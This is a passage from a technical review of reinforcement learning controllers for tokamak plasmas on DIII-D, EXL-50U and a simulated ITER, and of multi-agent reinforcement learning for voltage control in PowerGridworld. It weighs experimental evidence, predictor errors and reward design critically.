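The policy sets targets for the total power of eight neutral beams, which heat the plasma by firing fast atoms into it, and for the plasma's upper triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped the top half of its cross-section is. Conventional software turns these targets into coil currents and individual beam powers, whereas the magnetic controller that Subbotin and colleagues tested on the same machine commanded the coils directly.

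In each training step, the program drew a set of measured profiles from the archive, the policy chose a beam power and a shape, and the program calculated the reward from the predictor's output. Staff also watched the policy's behavior in simulated experiments. In *Engineers use AI to wrangle fusion power for the grid* (2024), a Princeton University release, team member SangKyeun Kim says that some of the policy's changes were too rapid and that the team worked to smooth them.

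### Six discharges

The experiments reproduced ITER's difficult conditions, with q near 3 at the edge and little torque from the beams. The table lists the discharges that Seo and colleagues describe individually.

| Discharge | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, βN target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, βN target 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | RL, k = 0.2 | Tearing at 5.5 s, then disruption |
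| 193280 | RL, k = 0.5 | No disruption before the planned end |
| 193281 | RL, k = 0.7 | No disruption before the planned end |
| 193282 | RL, with 1.8 MW of extra radio-frequency heating | Loss of current control at 3.1 s, disruption later |

Discharge 193280 is the main success. The RL policy kept adjusting both the power and the plasma's shape, and the estimated tearability stayed just below 0.5 until the end. The two conventional discharges used for comparison held a fixed pressure. The one with the higher target disrupted, and a later analysis found that the predictor would have given 200 milliseconds' warning. The one with the lower target survived, but the RL discharge had higher pressure over its whole duration.

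With k = 0.7, the policy raised the pressure harder at first. The tearability then reached about 0.7 at 3.5 seconds and did not come down. The plasma survived, but by the predictor's estimate it was at considerable risk for the rest of the discharge.

The most cautious policy, with k = 0.2, kept the tearability very low for five seconds but then failed. The predictor forecast an instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy tried to cut the beam power, but the power was already at its minimum. Operators had set that minimum to keep the plasma in H-mode, a state in which it holds heat well. The training had not included this limit, and the policy often reached it. The limit worked as designed and protected H-mode, but it also blocked further power cuts, the policy's main defense against tearing.

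Discharge 193282 was meant to test the policy with an extra heat source. An unrelated fault interrupted control of the plasma current, and the tearability briefly rose above the threshold before the policy brought it down. The plasma eventually disrupted because the current was too low. The policy seems to have handled the unplanned disturbance, but we can't tell from this discharge whether the plasma would have lasted with a normal current.

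### Weighing the result

Only four discharges ran under RL control, and two of them disrupted, so they provide little basis for conclusions about reliability. Seo and colleagues point out that every discharge in the session except 193266 disrupted before they applied RL control, and only two did afterwards. However, the earlier group includes discharges in which tearing began before the policy was due to take over. The two groups also ran one after the other instead of in random order, so anything else that changed during the session could have contributed to the difference.

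The team's conclusion that a moderate threshold works best rests on one discharge per setting, and similar discharges can end differently. Discharges 193207 and 193208 had almost identical settings, but only one developed a tearing instability. Chance could also have helped the discharge at k = 0.5 survive. The failure at k = 0.2 had as much to do with the power floor as with the threshold.

Seo and colleagues respond to the concern about the small number of discharges by saying that each one contains many control cycles, so it carries more information than a conventional experiment with fixed settings. Those cycles are fair evidence that the policy responds sensibly to changing conditions. They are weaker evidence about whether plasmas survive, because successive cycles in a discharge are closely related and each discharge gives only one final outcome.

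In a test on 1,000 samples from the archive, the policy reduced the tearability in 98.6% of the unstable cases and raised the pressure in 90.7% of the stable ones. The predictor calculated these responses, so the test confirms that the training worked but cannot reveal an error in the predictor. The predictor also calculated the low tearability in discharge 193280, but the absence of an actual tear in that discharge is independent evidence.

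The team also argued for RL over simpler methods. An earlier DIII-D controller cut the beam power whenever a learned score rose too high. Cutting the power lowers the pressure, which can make tearing more likely. The RL policy accounts for the predicted effects of its commands and has a second actuator. It also ran in harder conditions. Expected fusion gain scales with βN / q², so lowering q from 4 to 3 at the same pressure raises the gain by 78% but also makes tearing more likely.

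### When the predictor is wrong

A policy trained this way inherits the predictor's mistakes, and training can make them worse. Suppose several beam powers all have a true tearability of 0.6, and the predictor is off by up to 0.15. With k = 0.5, the accurately scored powers receive a negative reward, while a power mistakenly scored at 0.45 receives a reward equal to the full pressure. Training therefore favors the power whose tearability the predictor underestimates most, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

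The predictor returns the future pressure and tearability but not the future profiles, so each training step started from real measurements and looked only 25 milliseconds ahead. This kept errors from building up over a long chain of predicted plasma states, but it also kept the policy from learning about slower effects of its commands.

Predictions are least reliable where past data are sparse. The team restricted the policy to command ranges used in earlier experiments on ITER's conditions. After the experiments, they compared the inputs with the training data and found them neither unusually close to its center nor far outside it. This is reassuring, but a combination of ordinary inputs can still be new. Seo and colleagues note that the policy changed the upper triangularity much more than operators typically do, and data are most likely to be sparse for changes of that size. Because the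 team made the comparison afterward, it would not have stopped a policy that was moving away from its training data.

Measurement errors matter too, because the policy keeps the tearability close to the threshold. Changing the electron density by 10% altered the tearability in discharge 193280 by about 20% on average. With an error that size, a reported tearability of 0.45 could actually be 0.54, which is above the threshold.

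*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a later predictor with a blind spot. The researchers trained it on 6,050 discharges and used it in an experiment with 11 more. Whenever the predicted risk was high, a simple rule redirected microwave beams to the q = 2 surface, where they drive current that helps prevent an island. The predictor was right in nine discharges. Both failures came at a lower plasma current, where a different instability triggered the tearing. The researchers had left magnetic fluctuations out of the inputs because the tearing labels came from the same signals and the model might have relied on them too heavily. That choice also removed the information that could have revealed the trigger.

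The count of nine is slightly generous. In three of the discharges, the predictor forecast tearing, the rule redirected the beams, and no tearing followed. The control probably worked, since earlier discharges in the same conditions had torn, but nobody can check whether those three would have torn without it.

### Checks around the learned controllers

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes PACMAN, a software framework for running learned predictors and controllers on the machine. PACMAN checks incoming data for faults, such as a temperature at or below zero or a reading that is too old. If an essential input fails, the controller issues no command for that step. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. It also keeps every command between a minimum and a maximum.

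These checks are simple enough to inspect line by line, unlike the networks. But they protect the machine mostly by withholding action, and Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest that future versions could start a planned shutdown of the plasma instead. PACMAN is also too slow to control the vertical instability, so other controllers handle it.

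### Learning rotation control from the archive

Rotation helps to stabilize a plasma. Shortly before discharge 193207 tore, a drop in rotation was the only visible difference between it and its stable twin. Conventional controllers on DIII-D can regulate the average rotation. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) tried to control rotation at every distance from the center, again without a physics simulator. They used offline RL, which learns from a fixed set of records, with no new experiments during training.

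The researchers first trained 25 neural networks on about 18,000 past discharges. Each network uses the plasma's current state and the commands to predict its state 20 milliseconds later, and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. Unlike the tearing predictor, these networks forecast the plasma's profiles, so a policy can train on whole simulated discharges, though small errors can accumulate from step to step. To discourage model exploitation, the researchers ran each simulated discharge on one network chosen at random, because a strategy that relied on one network's mistake would tend to fail with the others.

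The policy set the beam power, beam torque, gas supply and microwave heating. Its reward was the negative of the squared difference between target and actual rotation, summed over 33 points. The researchers compared 13 training methods in simulation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, had the lowest average error, at 29.5. MOBILE and MOPO, two methods designed to avoid or penalize uncertain predictions, had errors of 33.0 and 84.6. Sonker and colleagues concluded that such penalties tended to make policies too cautious for this task. However, they tested the policies on the same 25 networks they had used for training. A policy that exploited a mistake common to all 25 would have scored well, so the comparison probably understates the value of caution on a real machine.

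In DIII-D discharge 203022, the policy took over at 1.5 seconds. When the target rotation fell at 3 seconds, the policy reduced the torque slightly and sharply increased the gas, and the measured rotation dropped. It followed the change in the target, but with a steady gap between the two. Tracking was clearly better in simulations of the same kind of task. In the real discharge, there was also a jump in rotation near the center that the researchers could not explain. It later subsided without any help from the policy.

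### Two versions of the same measurement

Sonker and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the measurements. After a discharge, a program called ZIPFIT reconstructs smooth profiles from the recorded data. The 25 networks learned from these reconstructions, and the policy trained on the networks' output. ZIPFIT profiles are not available during a discharge, so the policy instead receives noisier, less steady estimates from a faster program, RTCAKENN. The researchers added random noise to the policy's inputs during training, but this did not reproduce the differences between the two programs.

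Delays in the gas valves, beams and microwave sources, which the learned model left out, were another cause. Some of the beams and microwave sources also malfunctioned during the session. The policy received the current error but no running total of past errors, an input that Tracey and colleagues added on TCV to reduce lasting offsets. The study had only one real discharge to compare with simulation, which is not enough to show how much each cause contributed.

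The researchers tried training the networks on the real-time estimates, but the signals were too noisy for the networks to learn the plasma's behavior well. The archive also covers more than a decade of upgrades to DIII-D, so the same commands no longer produce the same plasma, a problem that better signals would not fix.

### Converting the training signals

In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the smooth signals for predicting the plasma and changed only the policy's input. They trained another network, the observation converter, on about 5,000 discharges for which both versions of the measurements exist. It takes a ZIPFIT profile and produces a plausible RTCAKENN estimate for the same moment, with random variation of a realistic size. At each training step, the learned model predicts the next smooth plasma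 state, the converter degrades it, and the policy computes its commands from the degraded version. The reward still uses the smooth state, which is closer to the plasma's actual state.

The new policy also has a memory. It receives a summary of the recent past, taken from the internal state of the prediction networks, which helps it to distinguish plasmas that look alike but are developing differently. And the reward now penalizes lasting errors through a running total I that fades over time:

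I at this step = 0.9 × I at the previous step + present error

A constant error e eventually brings the total, I, to 10e. The reward subtracts e² for the error itself and 0.2 × I², or 20e², for the total, so the combined penalty for a persistent error grows to 21 times the penalty for the error itself.

The team tested the converter by training policies with and without it, then running both on simulated real-time signals. The scores below are total rewards, and values closer to zero are better. The transformer is a second prediction model with a different architecture, which the team added in case the policy had exploited quirks of the first.

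| Task and test model | Trained without converter | Trained with converter |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, original networks | −1,032 | −405 |
| Rotation, transformer | −1,544 | −482 |
| Electron temperature, original networks | −353 | −247 |
| Electron temperature, transformer | −604 | −357 |

The improvement is large in every row. But the converter also generated the test signals, which favors policies trained with it. On discharges left out of its training, the converter accounted for about 66% of the variation in the real estimates. In a separate check on recorded RTCAKENN data, the policy's commands in response to the real signals correlated closely (0.97) with its commands in response to the converted ones, which suggests that the converter captures most of what affects the policy's commands.

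The team compared the system with and without the converter only in simulation. On DIII-D, the team had two discharges and used both to test the complete system, so these tests can't isolate the converter's contribution. Steady errors remained in both discharges. The measured rotation was on average 10 kilometres per second too high, or 7% of the average target. The electron temperature was 40% above its target, in a discharge where it was already rising steeply when the policy took over.

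In the rotation test, the estimated rotation spiked soon after the policy took control, which Sonker, Hu and colleagues attribute largely to diagnostic errors. The policy cut the beam power in response, though the plasma was probably not spinning that fast. This slowed the plasma too much, and the policy then used microwave heating to bring the rotation back up. Checks like PACMAN's can catch missing or impossible readings but would miss a false reading within the normal range. The training did not yet include sensor or actuator dropouts, which the researchers list as future work.

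## Reinforcement learning against conventional control on EXL-50U

The Chinese energy company ENN has tested a learned controller on its EXL-50U tokamak against the PID controller it would replace. Each controller ran part of the same discharge. EXL-50U is a spherical tokamak, shaped more like a cored apple than a ring doughnut. Its plasmas are naturally tall, which makes them harder to hold at the right height. The comparison is more direct than those on TCV and DIII-D, but it covers only 0.7 seconds of plasma in total for each controller.

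### What vertical control has to prevent

Xing and colleagues examined 251 discharges on EXL-50U, of which 95 (38%) disrupted. Of the causes they identified, 77% were vertical displacement events, in which the plasma escapes vertical control and moves up or down until it hits the wall. That works out to about 73 such events, or 29% of all discharges.

JET, a large European tokamak in England, had far fewer vertical displacements than EXL-50U. *Survey Into the Occurence of Disruptions and their Root Causes at JET* (de Vries, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) traced the causes of all 2,309 disruptions in 22,243 discharges. Over a decade, the disruption rate fell from about 15% to below 4%. Vertical instability was the final step in 3.9% of the unintentional disruptions, or about 0.3% of all discharges. The comparison is loose because the JET survey counted a vertical displacement only if it began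 before the plasma suddenly lost its heat, and EXL-50U may have used a different rule. EXL-50U was also trying new kinds of experiment, and JET's disruption rate was higher in exploratory campaigns.

Vertical displacement events are more dangerous than their frequency at JET suggests. Together with other vertical-stability problems, they accounted for 42% of the disruptions with the largest forces on the vessel relative to the plasma current. When the plasma's current collapses within milliseconds, the changing magnetic field drives currents through the surrounding metal, and the machine's own field pushes on them. In *Use of the disruption mitigation valve in closed loop for routine protection at JET*, Joffrin, Lomas and colleagues also list heat loads and runaway electrons among the dangers. The collapse accelerates these electrons to nearly the speed of light, and they can burn into the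 wall. Larger machines hold more energy and current, so a disruption can do more damage. According to de Vries and colleagues, ITER's engineering limits allow 10% of its high-current plasmas to disrupt and only 1% to develop a vertical displacement event.

A better feedback controller removes only some of the causes of disruptions. Control errors started 15.8% of JET's unintentional disruptions, and equipment failures started 22%. In some cases, the emergency shutdown caused a disruption by upsetting the plasma's shape and density. De Vries and colleagues credit the improvement at JET mainly to better-tuned experiments, extra safety checks and clearer operator interfaces.

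Murari, Nunes and colleagues report in *The influence of an ITER-like wall on disruptions at JET* that the low disruption rate rose to 10% when JET started using a new metal wall. Gerasimov (2020) gives an average rate of 16.1% for unintended disruptions from the start of operation with that wall until 2016. A low disruption rate on one version of a machine is therefore weak evidence that the next version will also have a low rate.

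### The plasma as a rigid body

To train and compare controllers, Xing and colleagues used a model in which the plasma can move but cannot change shape. The model treats the coils, the metal plates and the vessel wall as electrical circuits:

M* dI/dt + R I = Γ V

Here I is the vector of currents, R contains the resistances, V contains the applied voltages, and Γ assigns each voltage to its circuit. M* describes how strongly the circuits affect one another, including the effect of the plasma's movement. The full model has 386 variables, and one of its solutions, the vertical instability, grows exponentially. Because the plasma changes during a discharge, the program replaces the model every 10 milliseconds with one calculated from that discharge's measurements.

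To make the model match the machine, the researchers added noise and multiplied the simulated position by 2.6 for one discharge and 2.3 for another to correct a mismatch in the measurements. Without these changes, the simulated PID controller tended to lose the second plasma, which the real controller had held. The agreement therefore comes partly from fitting, and a new discharge might need a different factor.

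### Three ways to choose a voltage

Each controller sets the voltage on the fast vertical-control coils every 0.1 milliseconds. PID needs no model of the plasma. The second controller, a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), is a standard way to derive a controller from a model. The designer first writes down a cost:

J = ∫ (q₁z² + q₂v² + ru²) dt

where z is the plasma's displacement, v its vertical speed and u the voltage. The weights q₁, q₂ and r set the trade-off between accuracy and effort. For a linear model, a known calculation then gives the best control law, u = −(k₁z + k₂v). The team reduced the 386-variable model to two variables for this purpose. The result is optimal for the reduced model, though not necessarily for the plasma.

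The RL policy is a network with four layers of 256 units, trained with PPO in the full model. Training took 100,000 steps, equivalent to ten seconds of plasma. The reward at each step is the reduction in the plasma's distance from its target:

r = |z| one step earlier − |z| now

Over an episode, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final one, because the intermediate distances cancel. Discounting adds a small penalty for displacement along the way; without it, the path would not affect the total. An episode also ended if the plasma moved 5 centimetres, but the reward includes no extra penalty for this, whereas the reward on TCV included a large one. Losing the plasma therefore reduces the total reward by little more than leaving it 5 centimetres off target does.

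The policy's only input is the displacement, so it amounts to a fixed curve of voltage against displacement. An engineer could plot the whole curve and check it for odd behavior, which is impossible for a policy with 92 inputs, like TCV's.

### The comparison in simulation

The team prepared the LQR and RL controllers on a model of discharge 17567 and tested all the controllers on a model of discharge 16235. The target height rose by 50 millimetres, stayed there and returned to zero within a quarter of a second. The simulation included noise, a measurement offset and a 1-millisecond delay. The team also tested versions of LQR and RL with an added integral term, similar to the input that Tracey and colleagues used on TCV.

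| Controller | Time to settle | Time-weighted error | Typical voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | Never settled | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| RL | 10 ms | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| LQR with integral | 79 ms | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| RL with integral | 19 ms | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

The time-weighted error multiplies each error by the time elapsed, so a lasting offset counts for more than a brief one at the start. Xing and colleagues call the plain RL policy's accuracy comparable to that of PID, but its time-weighted error was more than twice as large. Adding an integral term, a component of conventional control, cut the policy's error to less than half of PID's, and the policy still used 15% less voltage. This comparison is fairer because PID has an integral term too.

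The PID controller in this test differed slightly from the one on the machine. It had a noise filter, and its integral term was 12.5 times weaker than in the PID settings used to check the model against experiments. Nobody retuned it for the test discharge, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The policy with the integral term did similarly well on models of three other discharges, so its result is less likely to be specific to one plasma.

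### Seven discharges on the machine

The RL policy has taken control in more than ten real discharges and kept the plasma stable during its assigned periods. In seven of them, the researchers compared PID control from 450 to 550 milliseconds into the discharge with RL control from 550 to 650. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 millimetres. RL used less voltage in all seven, even though its reward has no term for voltage.

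If the controllers were equally economical, RL would have a 1 in 128 chance of coming out ahead in all seven discharges. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the order of the test might. RL always ran second, on a plasma that PID had already steadied and that may have needed less correction. Running RL first in half of the discharges would separate the effect of the controller from the effect of the order. The paper also does not make clear whether the policy used on the machine had the integral term, which made a large difference in simulation.

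The existing PID controller holds plasmas that rest against the wall to within millimetres, but diverted plasmas commonly keep oscillating by about 5 centimetres. These oscillations prompted the work. In the seven comparison discharges, however, PID was mostly already holding the plasma to within a few millimetres when RL took over, so the trials do not show whether RL would reduce the large oscillations.

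They also contain too little data to reveal a change in the disruption rate. If RL halved the rate from 38% to 19%, a team would need about 85 discharges with each controller, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rarer failures require more discharges. To show with 95% confidence that vertical displacement events stay below ITER's limit of 1%, a team would need about 300 consecutive discharges without one.

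In discharge 20177, the policy stayed in command until 750 milliseconds, but its control worsened just after the scored period. The plasma current began to fall at 650 milliseconds, and the plasma then drifted from its target and oscillated more and more. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the growing difference between the plasma and the model. LQR controlled another discharge for 600 milliseconds, including the rise in current, with a typical deviation of 6 millimetres. The two discharges differed too much to rank the controllers, but the conventional model-based controller was clearly also usable.

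### Handing control back

The conventional control system runs EXL-50U outside the policy's assigned period, so it takes over as a fallback at a preset time. The voltage limit applies throughout. Xing and colleagues describe no monitor that would end the policy's period early if control deteriorated, and in discharge 20177 the policy kept control while the oscillation grew.

In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided control of the plasma differently. Their reinforcement learning policy ran the main coils, which control the plasma's current and overall position, while a PID controller ran the fast vertical loop. The handover from PID took 10 milliseconds, and the policy then ran for up to 650 milliseconds. Compared with one similar PID discharge, the average radial error fell from 16 to 5 millimetres,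 but the largest error in the plasma current rose from 19 to 32 kA.

The policy achieved this partly by reducing the current in the coils that mainly regulate vertical position. The researchers warn that this could weaken vertical stability in more demanding plasmas, and they recommend adding stability to the reward. The policy also left the shaping coils almost unused, because the reward did not include plasma shape. Policies trained on plasmas resting against the wall could not fully sustain diverted plasmas.

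Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the policy has no hard guarantees on coil limits or plasma boundaries, so the machine needs a fallback PID controller and interlocks. However, operators choose between PID and RL before a discharge, and the choice stays fixed during the main phase. Without an automatic trigger, the PID controller offers little protection against a failure that develops in milliseconds.

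### Controlling DIII-D without reconstructing the shape

The EXL-50U policy needs only the plasma's height, whereas conventional shape control needs the plasma's whole outline, which typically takes 1 to 2 milliseconds to reconstruct. On DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues skipped this reconstruction with a policy that turns raw magnetic signals into commands for 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second.

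The first controllers held the plasma's center well, but in one discharge with more heating than in the reference case, the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Higher pressure had enlarged the plasma, and the policy was also using 15% less total coil current. The simulated plasma had always cooled during a training episode, so training had included little sustained high pressure. For the next controllers, the team kept the pressure constant within each episode and varied it widely between episodes. Changes in heating then had no visible effect on the plasma's center or its X-point.

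These later controllers kept the outline within about 1.5 centimetres of its target on average and the center within 1 centimetre. The X-point was typically 4 centimetres off vertically. The detailed error statistics come from the last 100 milliseconds of control in 11 discharges, which excludes the disturbance when the controllers took over. The team did not score DIII-D's usual controller on the same task, so the experiments show that the method works but not that it outperforms that controller.

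Subbotin and colleagues propose that future power plants treat any plasma condition outside the known range covered in training as a failure and activate machine protection. This strict rule would supply the trigger that the EXL-50U arrangements lack. But a plant can check only what it measures, and some of the conditions varied in training, such as the plasma's internal temperatures, are rarely available in real time.

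### A false reading in a simulated ITER

*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) tested a policy in a simulation of a machine the size of ITER. Every half second, the policy adjusts the plasma's current, heating and elongation to reach targets for its stored energy and for the safety factor near its edge. It brought both within 5% of their targets in 85 of 100 test cases.

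The researchers then added a constant error to the energy measurement. The policy brought the false reading back to its target of 270 megajoules (MJ), which moved the real energy away from it. The real energy is the reading minus the added error:

| Added error | Final reading | Real energy |
|---|---|---|
| +50 MJ | 273 MJ | 223 MJ |
| None | 272 MJ | 272 MJ |
| −50 MJ | 268 MJ | 318 MJ |

Choi and colleagues present this response as appropriate because it shows that the policy reacts to measurements instead of replaying memorized settings. The result supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the policy is protected against faulty sensors. When the reading was 50 MJ too low, the policy increased the heating and left the plasma with 18% more energy than intended. A PID controller with an integral term would make the same kind of error. The remedy is a second, independent measurement,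 whichever controller the plant uses.

A separate test is better evidence of robustness. The team simultaneously changed the simulation's heat-loss physics, density and fraction of heating power absorbed by the plasma, without retraining the policy. The combined error was 5.3% in one altered version and 4.3% in another, compared with 3.2% in the original. These results come from a single training run. The simulation also leaves out delays in the magnets and heating systems, and it does not model the vertical instability, so a bad command could not cause the type of plasma loss that matters most on EXL-50U.

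### Controllers written by AI agents

AI can also help write a conventional controller. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes Praxist, a system in which language-model agents write programs, test them and pass their findings to later agents. One of its tasks was to control a simulated plasma like those in MAST-U, a British spherical tokamak. The winning program was a set of proportional and derivative rules rather than a neural network, and an engineer can read it line by line.

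The researchers compared the reinforcement learning controller with a strong baseline modeled on MAST-U's own control system, and with no feedback at all. Each controller was tested in 15 episodes of 100 steps (50 milliseconds) each. Each error figure is the value that the error stayed below in 95% of the scored steps.

| Controller | Steps survived (of 1,500) | Complete episodes (of 15) | Error, common period | Error, all steps survived |
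|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1,039 | 4 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| Conventional baseline | 1,222 | 11 | 2.99 | 4.42 |
| Praxist's controller | 1,264 | 10 | 2.86 | 4.65 |

The common period ends each episode at the point where the plasma without feedback failed. This cutoff avoids penalizing a controller for surviving into difficult late steps, but it discards the steps where the two feedback controllers differ most. Praxist's controller leads on two of the four measures, and the baseline leads on the other two. Neither passes the benchmark, which requires an error of 1.0 or less and a complete episode.

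The lead in survival is only 42 steps, and a repeat run of Praxist's controller scored 34 steps higher than the first. Resetting the simulator differently cut its score to 894. Both feedback controllers received the true values of the quantities they were controlling instead of noisy measurements, so the test doesn't show that either could work with a real machine's sensors. The baseline is a reconstruction that borrows some settings from Praxist's controller, so the result is weak evidence about the system that runs MAST-U.

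Readable code also let researchers check the agents' reasoning. Early tests suggested that the controller depended on carefully identified directions for adjusting each coil. Li and colleagues report that when a later test flipped half of those directions at random, the plasma survived 297 steps, compared with 298 under the original controller.

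## PowerGridworld and how it simulates grid control

Each tokamak policy controlled a single laboratory's equipment, but the solar panels, batteries and car chargers on a local power grid have many owners, and each device affects the voltage its neighbors receive. Biagioni and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to control so many devices centrally, because their combined physics is hard to model and their owners' goals conflict. They instead study multi-agent RL, in which several policies learn in the same simulation. An agent is a policy and the equipment it controls, such as a building's battery and air conditioning.

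Biagioni and colleagues at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory in Colorado, released PowerGridworld as open-source software on October 29, 2021. Researchers already had programs for training several policies at once, and simulators for particular tasks such as shifting buildings' electricity demand. PowerGridworld lets researchers quickly assemble new scenarios from different kinds of devices, and calculates power flow at every step of the simulation.

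Biagioni and colleagues write that PowerGridworld "does not provide carefully designed benchmarks", though other researchers sometimes call it a benchmark. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists it among the existing benchmarks for RL on power systems. A benchmark fixes the grid, weather, demand, limits and scoring so that two controllers' scores are comparable. PowerGridworld leaves all of these to the user, so a score from it can be interpreted only if the scenario is stated. Two papers that both report "zero violations in PowerGridworld" may have tested very different things.

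### One time step

The smallest building block is a component environment, which simulates one device. A user can combine a battery, some solar panels and a model of a building's temperature into one agent, then place any number of agents on the same grid. Each time step then runs as follows:

1. Each policy receives its agent's observation and returns an action, such as a charging rate for the battery and an air flow for the air conditioning.
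2. Each component calculates what the action does to its own device, and how much power the device draws or supplies.
3. The program adds up the power for each agent. A building that uses 40 kilowatts (kW) while its panels supply 15 and its battery supplies 10 draws 15 kW from the grid.
4. OpenDSS, a simulator of local distribution networks, combines these figures with the demand of all the other customers and solves the power flow.
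5. The program uses the resulting voltages to calculate rewards and to prepare the next observations.

The power flow is what connects the agents. At every bus, the engineers' term for a connection point, the power entering the network has to agree with the voltages. For bus k the condition is

P_k = Σⱼ V_k V_j [G_kj cos(θ_k − θ_j) + B_kj sin(θ_k − θ_j)]

where P is the power put in at the bus, V is the size of the voltage, θ is its phase angle, and G and B describe the lines between the buses. This is the form given by Feng, Liu and Chen (2022), in *Decentralized Voltage Control with Peer-to-peer Energy Trading in a Distribution Network*, who built on PowerGridworld. A second equation of the same kind covers reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but strongly affects voltage. Because each term contains the voltages at two buses, a battery that discharges at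 one bus changes the voltage at others, and so changes other agents' rewards.

### Three buildings that share a bus

In the first case study, three buildings share a bus and solar output drops suddenly. Each building has air conditioning, solar panels and a battery. Each agent's reward subtracts a penalty for uncomfortable temperatures and energy use, and one third of a penalty for any voltage outside the limits. The solar panels and batteries have no reward terms of their own.

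Training several policies together creates a difficulty that a single policy doesn't have. While one building's policy learns, the other two are changing as well, so the same action in the same conditions can lead to a different voltage from one day of training to the next. Biagioni and colleagues used an algorithm from OpenAI called MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which addresses this with a critic for each agent that receives the observations and actions of all three buildings. Training adjusts agent i's critic Qᵢ until

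Qᵢ(s, a) ≈ rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where s and a are everyone's observations and actions, s′ and a′ are those of the next step, rᵢ is the agent's own reward and γ is the discount factor. The algorithm then shifts the agent's policy towards actions that raise Qᵢ. The critic is necessary only during training, as on TCV, and afterwards each policy runs on its own building's observations.

The voltage violations were large at first but fell to zero by the end of 350 training iterations, and the agents' costs settled at a low level. These results come from the training scenario, with no conventional controller for comparison. They are good evidence that the three policies learned to keep the voltage within limits during this particular drop in solar output, but they don't show how the policies would perform on a different day or with a fourth building on the bus.

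### When nobody gains by fixing the voltage

Biagioni and colleagues call their even split of the penalty naive, and a small example shows why. Suppose the limits are 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., the weight λ is 1,000 and the voltage has fallen to 0.93. The total voltage penalty is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, and each of the three agents bears 6.67. Now suppose one building could restore the voltage by itself, but would incur a discomfort penalty of 10.

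| That building's choice | Cost to the building | Cost to all three |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the voltage | 10 | 10 |
| Leave it at 0.93 p.u. | 6.67 | 20 |

Leaving the voltage low raises the building's reward by 3.33 and lowers the group's by 10. A policy that maximizes the building's reward will therefore leave the voltage low, even though nothing went wrong in training.

If N agents share the penalty for a violation of size d, an agent gains by correcting it only when doing so lowers the rest of its reward by less than λd/N. The group gains whenever that loss is less than λd. In the example, the weight λ would have to exceed 1,500 before the building gained by acting. With 30 buildings it would have to exceed 15,000, so a weight that works for a small group can be far too low for a large one.

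A plausible reason the violations disappeared in the case study is that the comfort cost, in the version Feng and colleagues took from PowerGridworld, rises with the square of the temperature error, so small errors add little to it. Suppose that making the full correction of 0.02 p.u. still gives one building a comfort cost of 10. Making a third of the correction then gives it a cost of only 1.11, a ninth as much. Each building gains by contributing up to a third, and together they restore the voltage at a total cost of 3.33. However, a slightly larger voltage drop would not be fully corrected. If the voltage fell to 0.92, each building would still gain only by contributing the same amount, and the voltage would stay at 0.94, although the group would do better to correct it fully.

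Under any soft penalty, a policy can still violate a limit when preventing the violation would reduce its reward by more than the penalty does. Splitting the penalty among the buildings makes this more likely. Applying the full penalty to every building would avoid that effect, but all three might then respond at once. In the example, that would reduce comfort by 30 points and raise the voltage to 0.99, well above what was needed.

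Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *PowerNet*, use a different scheme for a group of small generators. They train each agent to give less weight to the results of distant agents, reasoning that its actions hardly affect them. Their reward also drops by 0.05 as soon as a voltage leaves the band from 0.95 to 1.05, and falls to −10 if the voltage goes below 0.8 or above 1.25. In PowerGridworld's example, the penalty starts from zero at the limit, so a very small violation barely lowers the reward. But the reward in *PowerNet* covers the voltages at the generators, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that voltages at other buses may still leave the normal range.

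### A heavier penalty with nothing to act on

Pan and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, raising the weight on the voltage penalty. Their task has twelve agents (four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads) on a network with 141 buses. They trained one set of policies with the standard voltage penalty and another with the penalty doubled. The voltage stayed within the permitted band of 0.94 to 1.06 p.u. under both sets.

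They then scored the same policies against a narrower band, 0.96 to 1.04. Under both sets, the voltage left this band in about 10% of time steps, compared with 18% when the devices weren't controlled. Doubling the penalty made no practical difference, probably because the voltage stayed within the wider band even without control, so the penalty during training was almost always zero. An operator who tightens a limit later can't rely on a heavy penalty in the original training to keep the voltage within the new limit.

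Some algorithms adjust the penalty weight automatically, raising it for as long as violations continue. Pan and colleagues report mixed results. In a task that schedules 54 power stations, a policy trained only to cut costs overloaded lines in 36% of steps. The automatic penalty reduced this to 6%, but the daily cost rose from £1.58 million to £3.50 million. In the twelve-agent task, policies with the automatic penalty broke the narrower voltage band in 17% of steps, more often than with the fixed penalty. Something similar happened in a third task, with six flexible loads, where Pan and colleagues suggest that violations became so rare that the algorithm had little left to learn from.

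### Three different agents that learn separately

PowerGridworld's second case study puts three unlike agents on one feeder, the local line that runs out from a substation.

| Agent | What it controls | What its reward penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Building with panels and a battery | Temperature in five zones, and its own devices | Uncomfortable temperatures |
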